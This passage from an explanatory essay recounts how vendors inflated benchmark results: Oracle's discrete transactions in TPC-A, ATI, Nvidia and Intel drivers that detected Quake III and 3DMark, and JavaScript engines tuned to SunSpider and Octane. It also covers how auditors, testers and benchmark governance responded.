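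| Do customers use it, or will they? | Finkelstein knew of none by March 1994 |

Five of the eight answers count against Oracle. Under the clause, a feature is a benchmark special if the "clear preponderance" of the evidence points that way, even if it doesn't fail every question. Oracle would probably have lost on that standard. Its best argument would have been that the clause itself describes TPC-A as representing simple, high-volume transaction processing, the kind of work for which Oracle recommended the option. To make that argument convincing, Oracle would have needed to show that customers used the option.

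Oracle didn't try. It kept advertising its TPC-A results in the months before the ban took effect, as Finkelstein complained, and Silicon Graphics published its Oracle7 result as late as April 1994. By October 1994 Oracle had withdrawn all its results. The clause had removed Oracle's main defence, that the rules did not forbid the option, and this ended the dispute without a ruling.

A closer case would leave a lot to judgement, because the clause doesn't specify how much weight each question carries or how many users are "significant". The question about customers is hard to apply to a new feature, since even a very useful one has no users at first, so the clause also accepts evidence that people will use it. Critics could infer little about discrete transactions from the lack of users in August 1992, but they could infer much more nearly two years later.

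When someone challenges a result, the TPC's Technical Advisory Board investigates and makes a recommendation, and then the full council votes. The council is made up largely of vendors, who are therefore judging their competitors. They can enforce a rule about plain facts more easily than clause 0.2, which requires them to assess a rival's purpose and predict what its customers will do. In September 2009, for example, the TPC fined Oracle for advertising that it was faster than a published IBM result (*Transaction Processing Performance Council Reprimands Oracle Corporation for Violations*, 2009), and members could check that advertisement against the list of published results.

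### What auditors and disclosure reports could catch

TPC-A had always required vendors to publish a full disclosure report with the program code, settings, prices and test results. Silicon Graphics said in its report that the benchmark used discrete transactions, which it called a "fully documented performance feature", and printed the code that requested them, including the trigger. It also tested atomicity and isolation for both discrete and ordinary transactions, and an independent auditor, Performance Metrics, checked the results. Disclosure gave critics the evidence they needed, but an auditor had no grounds to reject a feature that the rules still allowed.

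Independent audits were optional at first. In late 1993 the TPC decided that an auditor it had certified must approve every result before publication. Until then, the TPC could remove a bad result only after the vendor had publicised it and harmed competitors.

Suspicion continued under the new system. In the mid-1990s Computer Business Review found that most observers thought flagrant violations had largely stopped, but nobody would say that cheating had stopped. It reported that Oracle had added a "concurrency" option to release 7.3 solely to meet the conditions for running TPC-C, and that most customers did not use it. Clause 0.2 may well permit this, because it bans features whose main purpose is to raise performance, and this one existed to satisfy the benchmark's requirements.

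Closson (2006) had worked on an Oracle TPC-C result in 1998. In *TPC-C Result Proves DB2 is “Better” Than Oracle*, he hinted that database products contained many features that did nothing for real customers, though he didn't name any. He also wrote that the audit did not cover the installation of the software, and that the vendor did not have to install it from the copy it shipped to customers. An auditor could therefore confirm that a system ran the benchmark correctly without knowing whether a customer would receive the same software.

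## Graphics drivers that recognised Quake III and 3DMark

Graphics card makers had no equivalent of the TPC's auditors. In 2001, websites and magazines tested the cards, mostly with popular games, and compared them by frame rate, the number of pictures a card draws per second. The tests didn't check whether the card had drawn the pictures correctly, so reviewers had to judge that by eye. Between 2001 and 2009, testers caught ATI, Nvidia and Intel shipping drivers that recognised a test and handled it differently from other software.

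### How a driver can save work

A game describes each picture, or frame, as a set of triangles covered with images called textures. For each triangle, the graphics card runs a vertex shader, which works out where its corners go on the screen, and then a pixel shader, which calculates the colour of each point inside it. The card draws the new frame in a part of its memory called the back buffer while the monitor shows the previous one. The driver can replace shaders, and it can also skip some of the game's drawing commands.

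Some driver optimisations don't affect the picture, such as reordering shader instructions that don't depend on each other to suit the card. Others make the picture worse. Games usually store each texture in several sizes, so that the card can use a small copy for a distant wall. If the driver always picks the next size down, a texture 256 pixels square becomes one 128 pixels square. The card has a quarter as much data to handle, but the walls look blurrier.

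### ATI and Quake III

Reviewers relied heavily on the shooting game Quake III Arena. Lal Shimpi (2001), in *ATI's Radeon 8500*, called it one of the most reliable gaming benchmarks because its results were repeatable. ATI's Radeon 8500 card was 15% slower in Quake III than Nvidia's GeForce3 in a preview, but faster by the time of his review on 17 October 2001.

A week later the website HardOCP published a perturbation test, which used a program called the quackifier to change every "Quake" in the game's program file to "Quack". The Slashdot post *ATI Drivers Geared For Quake 3?* (alrz1, 2001) reported that the altered game ran about 15% slower on the same computer with the same driver, which means the original frame rate was about 18% too high. Shacknews' *ATI & Ducks* reported that HardOCP then found that ATI's driver searched for the letters "uake", which presumably let it match both "Quake"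 and "quake".

One Slashdot reader suggested that the renaming might have damaged the game, and wanted the altered version tested on an Nvidia card too. That would have been a sensible control, but screenshots supported a simpler explanation. The renamed game looked sharper because ATI's driver had been lowering the texture quality when the game ran under its real name. Accounts differ on how the driver did this. The Register's *Don't give a frag about ATI's Quake III driver tweaks* guessed that it compressed the textures more heavily. A Slashdot reader who summarised a German analysis wrote that it stored colours less precisely and used smaller copies of the textures.

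ATI's defenders argued that it had tuned a game its customers played. One of them, alrz1, called Quake III the biggest game on Windows and found the tuning perfectly acceptable. The Register pointed out that many players lower the picture quality themselves to gain speed, and that the difference in ATI's picture was obvious only when a screenshot was enlarged to four times its size. It also argued that a graphics card is a package of hardware and driver. ATI had given reviewers the same driver as everyone else, so the frame rates reviewers measured were the ones buyers would get.

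This defence has some force, since Quake III players did get the extra speed. But the game already had settings for anyone who preferred speed to detail. Reviewers had chosen high quality, and ATI's driver overrode that choice without their knowledge, so they were comparing a reduced picture on ATI's card with a full one on Nvidia's. The extra speed was also of little use at such high frame rates, and even alrz1 called the added frames "meaningless". Several Slashdot readers said that more people played Half-Life and its offshoot Counter-Strike, which reviewers rarely used as benchmarks. If ATI had mainly wanted to please players, it would have made more sense to speed up those games first.

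In the post that Shacknews printed, Carmack, Quake III's lead programmer, also wrote that a driver should never automatically trade away correct behaviour, even if its makers are sure nobody will notice. A later version of the game may depend on something the driver has stopped doing. He said this had already happened with Quake III and games derived from it, mostly through vendors' mistakes.

ATI soon replaced the driver. On 14 November AnandTech tested a new version and found that the Radeon's picture quality in Quake III now matched the GeForce3's. The Radeon ran at 209 frames per second, against 217 for the GeForce3 Ti 500, the faster model ATI was competing with. Weinand's *RADEON 8500* also judged the two cards practically level, and greyed out the old driver's scores because they were not comparable. ATI told AnandTech that its legitimate optimizations for Quake III now worked in every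 game built on the same engine.

ATI could therefore nearly match Nvidia in Quake III at full quality. It was still far behind in Unreal Tournament, where AnandTech measured 85 frames per second for the Radeon and 124 for the GeForce3. A reader who judged the cards by Quake III alone would have missed this gap even if the driver had not cheated.

### Nvidia's eight detections in 3DMark03

ATI's defence would not have worked for 3DMark, because it is a benchmark that nobody plays as a game. Futuremark's 3DMark03 ran four game-like scenes and combined their results into a score. Separate tests measured specific features, such as pixel shader speed. The camera followed a fixed path in each scene, so every card had to draw the same things.

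Hardware makers could pay to join Futuremark's development programme, and their fees helped fund the benchmark. Nvidia had left the programme and was publicly criticising 3DMark03. Futuremark had stopped publishing results obtained with three Nvidia drivers. TechSpot's *Futuremark disabling certain NVIDIA driver results* quotes Futuremark's explanation that it could not vouch for these drivers' scores because official statements described the drivers as optimized for 3DMark03.

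Members of the programme had a version of 3DMark with a "free camera" that they could steer while a scene ran. When they moved the camera off its normal path on an Nvidia card, parts of the scenery looked wrong. The websites ExtremeTech and Beyond3D published their findings, and Futuremark released its audit on 23 May 2003. The audit listed eight ways in which Nvidia's drivers detected parts of the benchmark. As far as Futuremark knew, no driver that Nvidia released before 3DMark03 came out did this.

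Three of the detections allowed the driver to skip a command to clear the back buffer. Programs normally give this command to erase the old frame before drawing a new one. At 1,024 by 768 pixels, the card has to reset 786,432 pixels each time. It can safely skip this if the new frame will cover the whole screen, as it would inside a room. In a view of outer space, where much of the screen may be left undrawn, the old frame shows through and the stars smear.

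Nvidia's driver avoided visible smears by relying on the camera's fixed path. In the second scene, set in and around a spaceship, it recognised a vertex shader and then followed its own instructions to clear the buffer only when the normal camera showed outer space. When testers kept the free camera outside the ship for the whole scene, they saw the smearing switch on and off. The other two detections of this kind used the loading screen and a vertex shader in the third scene.

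After a fourth detection, the driver cut away part of the sky in the last scene, a landscape with water. It added two clipping planes, invisible boundaries beyond which the card draws nothing, just outside the normal camera's view. A viewer of the benchmark therefore saw a complete sky, but a tester using the free camera could turn and see it end abruptly.

A driver may reasonably skip drawing what the player can't see, provided it works out what is visible in each frame. Nvidia's clip planes were fixed in place, which was safe only because its engineers knew where the camera would go. In a game, where the player controls the view, the same planes would have removed part of the visible sky. Intel's faulty eqntott code had similarly relied on SPEC's fixed input data.

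Two more detections replaced whole pixel shaders in the last scene, one for the water and one for the sky. Nvidia's versions produced a similar but not identical picture. Futuremark compared the water with the output of the DirectX reference rasterizer, a Microsoft program that defines the correct result. On some systems, the new water shader more than doubled the frame rate early in the scene.

Futuremark could not fully explain the last two detections. One involved a vertex shader in the first scene, and blocking it reduced the frame rate, but Futuremark had not determined why. The other covered the shaders in the feature tests, and blocking it cut Nvidia's speed in the pixel shader test by more than half.

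### Swapping two registers

Most of these detections stopped working after a trivial change to the shader. A shader keeps its intermediate results in numbered slots called registers. Suppose it puts the colour of the water in register 0 and the colour of a reflection in register 1, then adds them. If the tester swaps the two register numbers wherever they occur, the shader does the same calculations and gets the same colour, but its code no longer matches the original that the driver was written to detect.

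The Register's *ATI admits it ‘optimised’ drivers for 3DMark 03* reported that Futuremark had renamed the benchmark's program file, as HardOCP had done with Quake III. Futuremark's account instead mentions changes to the loading screen and the shaders. This matters because a driver that recognises individual shaders might still have detected the benchmark after the file was renamed.

Futuremark put these changes into a new version, build 330. With Nvidia's 44.03 driver, a GeForce FX 5900 Ultra scored 5,806 on the old build and 4,679 on the new one, a drop of 19.4%. The audit gave the drop as 24.1%, but that is the inflation figure, meaning how much higher the old score was than the new one. Neowin's *Futuremark backs down on Nvidia cheat claims* reported that tests by the news site ZDNet found drops of 14 to 22% on Nvidia's latest cards.

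ATI's Radeon 9800 Pro lost only 1.9% overall, within the 3% Futuremark allowed for measurement error. But almost all of the loss came from the last scene, where the result fell by 8.2%, and Futuremark concluded that ATI's driver was detecting that scene too.

ATI admitted that its driver replaced 3DMark's water and sky shaders, the same two that Nvidia had replaced, but denied cheating. Its spokesman Chris Evenden said ATI's versions were "mathematically and functionally identical" to Futuremark's, and that ATI had only rearranged the instructions to suit its chip. ATI said it would still remove them from its next driver release, because some people could use them to question benchmark results.

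If Evenden's description was accurate, ATI's card did all the work and drew the right picture, unlike Nvidia's. The Register asked whether that was not a driver's job. But ATI's gain largely disappeared when Futuremark altered the shaders, whereas a general method of rearranging instructions would still have worked. This suggests that ATI's engineers had prepared faster versions of those two shaders in particular. Carmack had mildly criticised this kind of exact matching. The Register also doubted that ATI would have mentioned the replacements if Futuremark had not found them.

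### Futuremark stops calling it a cheat

In its audit, Futuremark had called Nvidia's methods cheats and said they were totally different from optimization. Ten days later, after talks with Nvidia, it declared in a joint statement that the driver design was "an application specific optimization and not a cheat". TweakPC's *Futuremark und NVIDIA* (2003) reproduces the statement.

Futuremark justified the change by saying that graphics chips now differed as much as processors did, and that each ran fastest with code written for it. Its processor benchmark, PCMark2002, already used different versions of some tests for AMD and Intel chips. Nvidia said it normally worked with game developers to tune their games for its cards, and would have preferred to do the same with 3DMark03.

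The underlying technical problem was that no setting made ATI's and Nvidia's cards do exactly the same arithmetic. Carmack's post on driver tuning, which Warp2Search also printed as *Driver Strategies By id Software's John Carmack*, explains that ATI's chip did shader arithmetic with 24-bit numbers, while Nvidia's could use 16-bit or 32-bit numbers and also had a 12-bit mode for whole numbers. A 16-bit number holds about three significant decimal digits and a 32-bit number about seven. Nvidia's card was usually faster than ATI's when it used 16-bit numbers and slower when it used 32-bit ones.

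In Carmack's game Doom 3, then in development, ATI's card was faster when both cards ran the same standard shaders, but Nvidia's was faster when it ran shaders written specially for it. A benchmark with only one version of each shader could therefore underestimate how well Nvidia's card would run games whose developers had written a second version for it.

That may partly excuse the water and sky shaders, but not the clipping planes or the skipped buffer clears, which had nothing to do with arithmetic and depended on knowing the camera's path. The joint statement did not explain them. Futuremark had withdrawn the word "cheat" but none of its technical findings. It also kept build 330, saying that its rules forbade any change to the benchmark's workload.

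The Register's *FutureMark* (2003) suggested that Futuremark could not risk antagonising Nvidia. Each company seemed to have gained something, since Nvidia had apparently stopped claiming that 3DMark03 was deliberately biased. Nvidia rejoined the development programme in August (Futuremark, 2003). A company that depends on hardware makers for fees is in a weak position to accuse one of them, though none of this proves that Nvidia pressured Futuremark.

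Futuremark had said it would consider writing separate tests for each chip, but The Register saw problems with that too. Futuremark would have to update the benchmark whenever a vendor found a new optimization, making older scores less useful for comparison. If an update included ATI's improvements but Nvidia's came too late, Nvidia would accuse Futuremark of bias.

### The gains return, and Futuremark starts approving drivers

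Build 330 blocked the detections only briefly. Tom's Hardware ran it with the 44.03 driver that Futuremark had audited and again with a newer one, 45.23. The FX 5900 Ultra's score rose from 4,729 to 5,715, close to the 5,806 it had reached before the audit. Most of the individual tests also sped up:

| Result on the FX 5900 Ultra, build 330 | Driver 44.03 | Driver 45.23 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
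| Overall score | 4,729 | 5,715 | +21% |
| First scene | 160.1 | 169.7 | +6% |
| Second scene | 37.6 | 42.5 | +13% |
| Third scene | 30.5 | 33.9 | +11% |
| Last scene | 19.1 | 33.9 | +77% |
| Pixel shader test | 19.4 | 47.7 | +146% |
| Fill rate, single texture | 1,479.9 | 1,479.6 | 0% |

The largest gains came where the audit had found replaced shaders and where blocking a detection had cut Nvidia's speed by more than half. The result of the fill rate test, which measures how quickly the card can draw pixels, did not change. On an older GeForce 4, which scored zero in both the last scene and the pixel shader test, the new driver raised the overall score by only 2%.

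Tom's Hardware concluded that the optimizations Futuremark had disabled were active again. The figures alone don't prove this, since a driver that had become better at translating shaders in general would have produced a similar pattern. But according to *More ATi nVidia optimizations*, a forum post by olefarte about tests by the website Digit-Life, the site found that Nvidia's 44.6x drivers could recognise all of build 330's altered shaders. This would not have been difficult, because build 330 was public and Nvidia's engineers could study the altered shaders and add them to the list.

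Digit-Life also used a program called AntiDetector to prevent drivers from recognising an older benchmark, 3DMark 2001. Nvidia's card lost more than 1,200 points and ATI's lost almost 400. Digit-Life thought neither company was likely to stop the practice.

Futuremark then issued guidelines in September 2003 that prohibited drivers from detecting 3DMark, directly or indirectly, unless Futuremark had approved the detection to work around a hardware fault (Futuremark 2003). Drivers were also not allowed to change the picture quality that 3DMark requested, or to use what their developers had learned by studying the benchmark's data. Optimizations remained acceptable if they benefited applications in general and the picture was mathematically consistent with Microsoft's reference rasterizer.

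These rules would have banned ATI's shaders as well as Nvidia's, since ATI's driver had to recognise the benchmark to use them. They would also have banned the clipping planes on two grounds, because the driver that inserted them both detected a shader and used knowledge of the camera's path. Futuremark accepted that tuning for a single program might be fine in games, but argued that in a benchmark it only manipulated the result.

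In November Futuremark released another version, build 340, which changed the code again so that drivers' existing methods of detecting the benchmark would fail. From then on, its official statistics and comparisons would include only scores obtained with build 340 and an approved driver (Futuremark, 2003). It published a list of the approved drivers, which it had tested and found to give valid scores.

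The approval list was more useful than another patch because Nvidia had undone the build 330 patch by releasing a new driver. Under the list, a new driver produced no official scores until Futuremark had examined it, so a vendor could not rise in Futuremark's rankings while testers were still looking for the trick. Magazines could still print unapproved scores, and Futuremark's testers could miss well-hidden code that recognised the benchmark.

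### Intel and 3DMark Vantage

Intel's case in 2009 was harder to judge, because its driver drew the correct picture and treated several real games the same way as the benchmark. Intel built simple graphics chips into the motherboards of inexpensive computers. According to Linux Today's *Intel graphics drivers employ questionable 3DMark Vantage optimizations*, Intel's rival AMD told Futuremark that a new Intel driver contained optimizations aimed at 3DMark Vantage, a successor to 3DMark03.

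The website Tech Report tested Intel's graphics driver by renaming the benchmark's file from "3DMarkVantage.exe" to "3DMarkVintage.exe". According to a repost of its article, *Intel graphics drivers employ questionable 3DMark Vantage optimizations* (2009), the overall score was 37% higher under the original name. The graphics score was 46% higher, while the main processor score was nearly 10% lower.

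When Intel's driver recognised the benchmark, it moved some of the graphics work to the main processor. TechPowerUp reports that the processor was much busier during the graphics tests when the benchmark ran under its original name, though the picture looked the same. Intel replied that its drivers were designed to shift tasks such as calculating the positions of triangles to the processor whenever the graphics chip was overloaded. The driver also recognised Crysis, Call of Juarez, Lost Planet and Company of Heroes, and Tech Report saw similar behaviour in Crysis Warhead.

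Intel's defence was therefore stronger than Nvidia's, since people who played those games received the same help. But if the aim was to relieve an overloaded chip, the driver could have measured how busy the chip was instead of checking for program names. A game missing from its list could overload the chip just as badly and get no help. 3DMark Vantage's graphics score was also supposed to measure the graphics chip's performance, but some of the speed now came from a processor that, in many games, would have had other work to do.

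According to TechPowerUp (2009), Futuremark's policy prohibited a driver from detecting the Vantage program and then altering any part of the workload, except to set up systems with several graphics chips. Futuremark had not approved any of Intel's Windows 7 drivers, so the inflated score would not have counted as valid.

Tech Report also compared the Intel system with one that used AMD's 785G graphics. According to a Tech Report passage quoted on TechPowerUp, the Intel system scored 2,931 in Vantage with detection and 2,132 without it, while the AMD system scored 2,161. Detection turned a near tie into a 36% lead for Intel. In Crysis Warhead, however, the AMD system ran at 30 frames per second, twice the Intel system's rate, even with Intel's driver shifting work to the processor.

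Removing the inflation corrected only part of this error. The two systems then scored almost the same, so a buyer who relied on the scores would still not have guessed that one ran this game twice as fast.

### Tuning for games today

By 2004, reviewers had begun to accept drivers that recognised games. ATI introduced Catalyst AI, a driver feature that replaced a shader in the newly released Doom 3. The original shader looked up the brightness of highlights in a table, and ATI found that its card could calculate the values faster. Its engineers compared finished pictures and chose the formula that gave the closest match, so the result was not identical. Wilson (2004), in *Behind the Mask with Optimization and Catalyst AI*, still considered this a good optimization, but thought it would be safer to ask the game's developer for the right formula.

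Catalyst AI's changes to Doom 3 departed further from the original than ATI's 3DMark03 shaders, which ATI had described as mathematically identical to the ones they replaced. But Doom 3 was a game ATI's customers were playing, and they could turn Catalyst AI off and compare the images. In the Quake III case, ATI had not explained the changes to customers or given them a way to turn them off.

Graphics drivers now often include optimizations for popular games, from more efficient use of memory to complete replacement of shaders, according to UL Benchmarks' *Which Intel Arc graphics drivers are approved for use with 3DMark*. UL Solutions, which took over Futuremark's benchmarks, still forbids such optimizations for 3DMark. Its *Benchmark Rules and Guidelines* requires a system to run the benchmark "as if it were any other application".

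This distinction came up again when Intel launched its Arc graphics cards. Before releasing one driver, Intel told UL that it included optimizations for 3DMark. UL approved the driver on condition that a setting called Advanced Performance Optimizations, which was off by default, stayed off. According to SteamDB, UL then updated its hardware-detection component to check the setting too. This was much easier to handle than the 2009 case because Intel had disclosed the optimization and provided a way to disable it.

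An approved 3DMark score therefore shows how a card performs without driver code written specifically for that test. A popular game may run better than the score suggests because the driver contains special code for it. Tests of a particular game are more useful to buyers who care about that game, but Futuremark warned in its 2003 audit that a driver can recognise when a game's built-in benchmark is running, speed up only the benchmark, and return to normal when someone starts to play. It added that such a cheat would be almost impossible to prove without the game's source code and its developer's help.

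## JavaScript engines and the retirement of browser benchmarks

Browser makers have also tuned their products to benchmarks. Engineers mostly did this work in good faith, but it still made the scores lose much of their meaning. Every browser has an engine that runs the JavaScript programs in web pages. The engine parses the source code, which means working out its structure, and compiles the parts that run often into fast machine instructions. It also reclaims memory that the program no longer needs, which is called garbage collection. SPEC scores exclude compile time, but a JavaScript engine does all this while the user waits. If optimizing a function takes 50 milliseconds and saves only 10, the page gets slower.

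Apple's SunSpider was the best-known early test of these engines. *SunSpider 0.9.1 JavaScript Benchmark* described it as a balanced test of problems that developers really solved with JavaScript. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, pointed out in *Benchmarks* (2012) that SunSpider's 26 tests took only 200 to 300 milliseconds in total, or about 10 milliseconds each, so measurement error was significant.

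Competition on SunSpider and its successors still did a lot of good. In *The truth about traditional JavaScript benchmarks* (JavaScript Weekly, 2016), Benedikt Meurer, an engineer on Chrome's V8 engine, cited reported speedups of up to a thousandfold and doubted that JavaScript would have become nearly as fast without SunSpider.

### Internet Explorer 9 and the unused calculation

In November 2010 Microsoft released a preview of Internet Explorer 9 that beat every other browser on the SunSpider benchmark. Rob Sayre, a Mozilla engineer, noticed that it ran one test, math-cordic, at least ten times faster than its rivals. Softpedia (2010) reported times of about 1 millisecond for Internet Explorer 9 and 10 milliseconds for its rivals. The 9-millisecond difference was only 3 to 4.5% of a total SunSpider time of 200 to 300 milliseconds, but the leading browsers' totals were by then so close that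 it could change their ranking.

According to LiveSide, which quoted his posts, Sayre made two altered copies of math-cordic, one with an extra `true;` statement and the other with an extra `return;`. Neither addition should have affected the speed, but Internet Explorer slowed sharply and lost its huge lead.

Microsoft attributed the original result to dead-code elimination, the deletion of useless work that had also distorted Dhrystone scores. Here is a simple case:

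```
function addNumbers() {
  var total = 0;
  for (var i = 1; i <= 1000; i++) {
    total = total + i;
  }
}
```

The loop adds the numbers from 1 to 1,000 and gets 500,500, but the function ends without returning the total or storing it elsewhere, so an engine can delete the loop. If the programmer adds `return total;` before the final brace, the engine has to produce the total. If she puts `true;` inside the loop instead, nothing uses that value, so a thorough optimizer should still delete the loop.

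The math-cordic test approximates a sine and a cosine in 12 steps and then throws the results away. In *HTML5, and Real World Site Performance*, Microsoft denied that it had written a "special case optimization" for any benchmark. It said the test happened to be written in exactly the way that triggers a general optimization. The engine looked for only a few kinds of dead code, it said, because analysing code takes time and can make a page less responsive.

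Sayre replied that Internet Explorer's analysis covered the operations that math-cordic used but left out multiplication and division, which take longer, so removing them would save more time. He concluded that Microsoft had tested the optimization only on SunSpider.

Sayre's experiment could not settle the question, because an unfinished general optimizer might also have failed on an unfamiliar statement. His point about multiplication is better evidence that SunSpider had guided Microsoft's choices. Still, deleting the loop was correct, and Microsoft was right that the test was badly designed. Microsoft acknowledged that rewriting the test would bring its result into line with other browsers'.

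Mozilla had already found the same weakness while improving its own engine. In the May 2010 bug report *SunSpider*, Nethercote (2010) warned that four other tests never used their results. Firefox's dead-code elimination could already reduce part of one of them to an empty loop. He suggested making the tests record and print a value, much as SPEC does.

WebKit, the project behind Safari's engine and SunSpider, took 14 months to act on this. On 2 July 2011, its developer Stachowiak changed the four tests and math-cordic. He wrote in *Changeset 90317* (2011) that he was trying to stop engines from deleting the calculation or replacing it with a constant. In Stachowiak's bug report (2011), also titled *SunSpider*, a reviewer asked whether the test should also check the final total.

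### Tuning V8 for SunSpider and Kraken

Some of V8's tuning was harder to defend than Microsoft's. Garbage collection could interrupt a program for 30 milliseconds, a large part of SunSpider's running time. SunSpider opened each test in a new frame, a small page inside the main one, and closed it soon afterwards. V8 detected frames that opened and closed this quickly and collected garbage between tests to avoid interrupting them.

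This was signature detection, although V8 recognised the benchmark by its behaviour rather than its name or code. Meurer knew of no benefit to real websites. An application that opened and closed frames in the same way could run more slowly, because V8 would keep triggering garbage collection.

V8 also used to cache recently calculated sines and cosines. This sped up a SunSpider test that used the same three angles 204 times each, but the extra lookup slowed most real programs, which kept needing new values. The team removed the cache in 2013 and 2014 and accepted a lower SunSpider score.

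Meurer demonstrated a subtler problem with Kraken, a benchmark Mozilla released in 2010. One test repeatedly divides a number by 2,048 and keeps the remainder. Division is slow, but 2,048 is a power of two, so a processor can get the remainder by keeping only the number's last 11 binary digits. V8 detected that the divisor was always 2,048 and used this shortcut.

Meurer then made the test perform the same operation once with 1,024 as the divisor, without using the result. V8 stopped using the shortcut, and the test's running time rose from 64 to 81 milliseconds. If the score is the inverse of the time, the shortcut had inflated it by 81/64 − 1, or about 27%. A newer V8 compiler checked each divisor as the program ran and used the shortcut for any power of two. It took 69 milliseconds on both versions of the test, which was slightly slower on the original but much more predictable.

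### Why the V8 team retired Octane

Google released Octane in August 2012 to replace artificial tests like SunSpider's with more realistic ones. Chromium Blog's *Octane* (2012) announced five new tests taken from well-known web applications and libraries. The later version had 15 programs, two of which produced separate scores for speed and pauses, making 17 results.

The V8 team stopped recommending its own benchmark, Octane, in a blog post on 12 April 2017. *Retiring Octane* credited the benchmark with making demanding JavaScript applications much faster and reducing long pauses for garbage collection. But by 2015 most engines had made the improvements needed to score well. After that, engineers could raise their scores further mainly through changes that did little for real pages, and some of those changes did harm.

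One such change exploited a bug in Box2DWeb, a physics program in Octane. The program used `<` and `>=` to check which of two objects came first. JavaScript converts ordinary objects like these to text before comparing them, and both become "[object Object]", so `<` always gives false and `>=` always gives true. Meurer made V8 skip the conversion and return those results directly.

The V8 team reported a gain of about 15%. Meurer's figures show that this refers to the Box2D test alone, whose score rose from 48,063 to 55,359 when he edited the benchmark to have the same effect as the optimization. He had expected other programs to contain the same mistake but later admitted he was wrong. According to the V8 team, the optimization had no real-world effect and made other comparisons harder to speed up.

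A perturbation test might have shown little inflation, as with matrix300, because V8 applied the optimization to any program that compared objects in this way.

Another change, to how V8 manages memory, did real damage. V8 puts new objects in a small area of memory that it clears often, and copies those still in use to a long-term area. Octane's Splay test builds a huge tree, nearly all of whose parts stay in use, so V8 spent much of its time copying them. The engineers changed V8 to track which lines of code created long-lasting objects and put later objects from those lines directly into the long-term area. The test's score for short pauses rose by more than 250%.

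Many web frameworks, which provide ready-made code for building applications, create different kinds of objects through one shared function. At startup, this function may create objects that last for hours, so V8 starts putting everything the function creates in long-term memory. Later the function creates temporary objects, which fill that memory and force V8 to run slow, thorough garbage collections. Developers who used the Ember framework complained loudly, and the V8 team confirmed that the tuning had slowed Ember down.

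Other optimizations had similar drawbacks. V8 copied the code of small functions to wherever they were called, which avoided the overhead of each call but took more compilation time and memory in real applications. A shortcut for checking an object's type, tailored to a few cases in Octane, significantly slowed programs on Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside the browser.

Meurer insisted that the team had added its Octane optimizations in good faith, believing that the benchmark represented real programs. But he presented one trick, for Octane's Mandreel test, as an example of how vendors cheat. V8 skipped a preliminary parse of one enormous function, which nearly tripled its score for keeping pauses short. He thought the trick probably did little harm elsewhere.

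The larger problem was that Octane used the engine differently from most websites. Meurer reported that V8 spent more than 70% of Octane's running time executing JavaScript and collecting garbage. During ordinary browsing, executing JavaScript took less than 30% of the time and collecting garbage never took more than 5%. If engineers halved the time for both, Octane would take at least 35% less time, while browsing would take at most 17.5% less. The saving in browsing might be smaller if the faster code took longer to compile.

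The V8 team replaced Octane with about 25 real websites, including Facebook, Wikipedia and Reddit. One tool recorded each page and replayed it identically, so engineers could compare versions of V8. Another showed where the engine spent its time, which on most sites was in the parser and compiler. The team reported that the resulting optimizations made pages load 10 to 20% faster on average in 2016.

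The V8 team could still tune too closely to 25 sites, especially since it chose them. But people visit those sites, so even an improvement that worked only on them would help someone, unlike the Box2D trick.

Retiring a benchmark doesn't make people stop using it. Browser makers had already stopped recommending SunSpider, but in 2016 Meurer complained that the technology press still used it to compare phones. Some phone makers shipped old versions of V8 because those versions scored higher, leaving users with security holes that Google had already fixed. The V8 team had no official list of Octane results, so it couldn't exclude new scores as SPEC could when it dropped matrix300.

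### Speedometer and its three owners

The V8 team found that another benchmark, Speedometer, used the engine in much the same way as the 25 websites it had studied. Speedometer, which WebKit released in 2014, builds the same to-do list with several web frameworks, then adds, completes and deletes items as a user would. Other companies had little formal control over it at first. When version 2.0 was nearly ready, Osmani (2017), in *Speedometer 2.0*, asked other browser makers to approve it but said the launch did not depend on their answer.

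Version 3.0 changed this. *Announcing Speedometer 3.0* (2024), by contributors from Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla, called it the first major browser benchmark developed jointly by the makers of all three major browser engines. These are Blink, which Chrome and Microsoft's Edge use, Firefox's Gecko, and WebKit. Speedometer's governance policy requires more agreement for more important changes:

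| Change | Approval needed |
|---|---|
| No effect on the official benchmark, such as a comment in the code | One reviewer from any of the three projects, other than the author |
| Small effect, such as a bug fix or a change to an official test | Two projects, with no strong objection from the third within 10 business days |
| New version of the benchmark or new governance rules | All three projects |

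No project can therefore release a new version that favours its own engine unless both rivals agree. But website developers and users have no vote, so the policy offers less protection against a flaw that benefits all three engines.

One such weakness was in Speedometer's timer. WebKit's *Speedometer 2.1* noted that some engines postponed work to make the part that ran immediately look shorter. Speedometer tried to count the postponed work too, but according to WebKit's *Speedometer 3.0*, the timer in version 2 could stop before the browser had redrawn the page. Version 3.0 waits for the redraw. It also adds tests of charts, text editors and news sites to the existing to-do list tests.

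Speedometer 3.1, the current version, corrects mistakes in these new tests. *Announcing Speedometer 3.1* explains that the simulated news sites had given different browsers slightly different amounts of work. In a test that draws charts, one timed step measured nothing because the work happened later. The corrections changed scores only slightly, but browser makers still use small differences in their marketing and disputes. MacRumors' *Apple's WebKit Rules Reportedly Cost iOS Users Almost 30% Browser Performance* (2026) reported that in June 2026 Microsoft engineers publicised an experimental version of Edge for iPhones that scored 49.27 against Safari's 38.3.

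Google has published some evidence of how much users gain from higher benchmark scores. In 2026 the Chromium Blog reported that some leading Android phones scored 20 to 60% higher than the previous year's models on Speedometer and LoadLine, a test of page loading. For real users, pages loaded 4 to 6% faster on the newer phones, and the slowest responses to taps and typing improved by 6 to 9%. Real pages also have to wait for the network, so the difference doesn't prove that the scores were inflated, but a buyer who relied on them would have expected pages to load much faster than they did.

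Even a benchmark with sound tests can start to reward trivial gains as engines improve. JetStream 2, which measured heavier calculations, based part of its score on how quickly an engine started programs in WebAssembly, a compact format for code written in languages such as C++. This part was calculated as 5,000 divided by the time in milliseconds, so cutting the time from 2 milliseconds to 1 raised the score from 2,500 to 5,000, though no user would notice the difference. The clock rounded times under a millisecond down to zero, and *Introducing the JetStream 3 Benchmark Suite*, published by WebKit, reports that WebKit's engine became fast enough on some small programs to earn an infinite score. The developers first capped the score at 5,000. They then replaced the formula in JetStream 3, released in March 2026 under the same kind of joint governance as Speedometer.

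In *What's Next For Speedometer*, Brian Grinstead of Mozilla (2024) hoped, like SPEC, to replace the benchmark before engineers began tuning to its quirks. Speedometer 3 came out six years after version 2, and he wanted a significantly shorter wait for version 4. He also wanted the new version to have more tests, as different from one another as possible.

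## Phones that ran faster when a benchmark app was open

Phone makers raised benchmark scores by having their phones detect a benchmark app and run the processor harder while it was open. The phones still did all the work and gave the same answers. Reviewers exposed the practice across much of the industry in 2013, and new cases have appeared every few years since.

### Trading heat and battery life for speed

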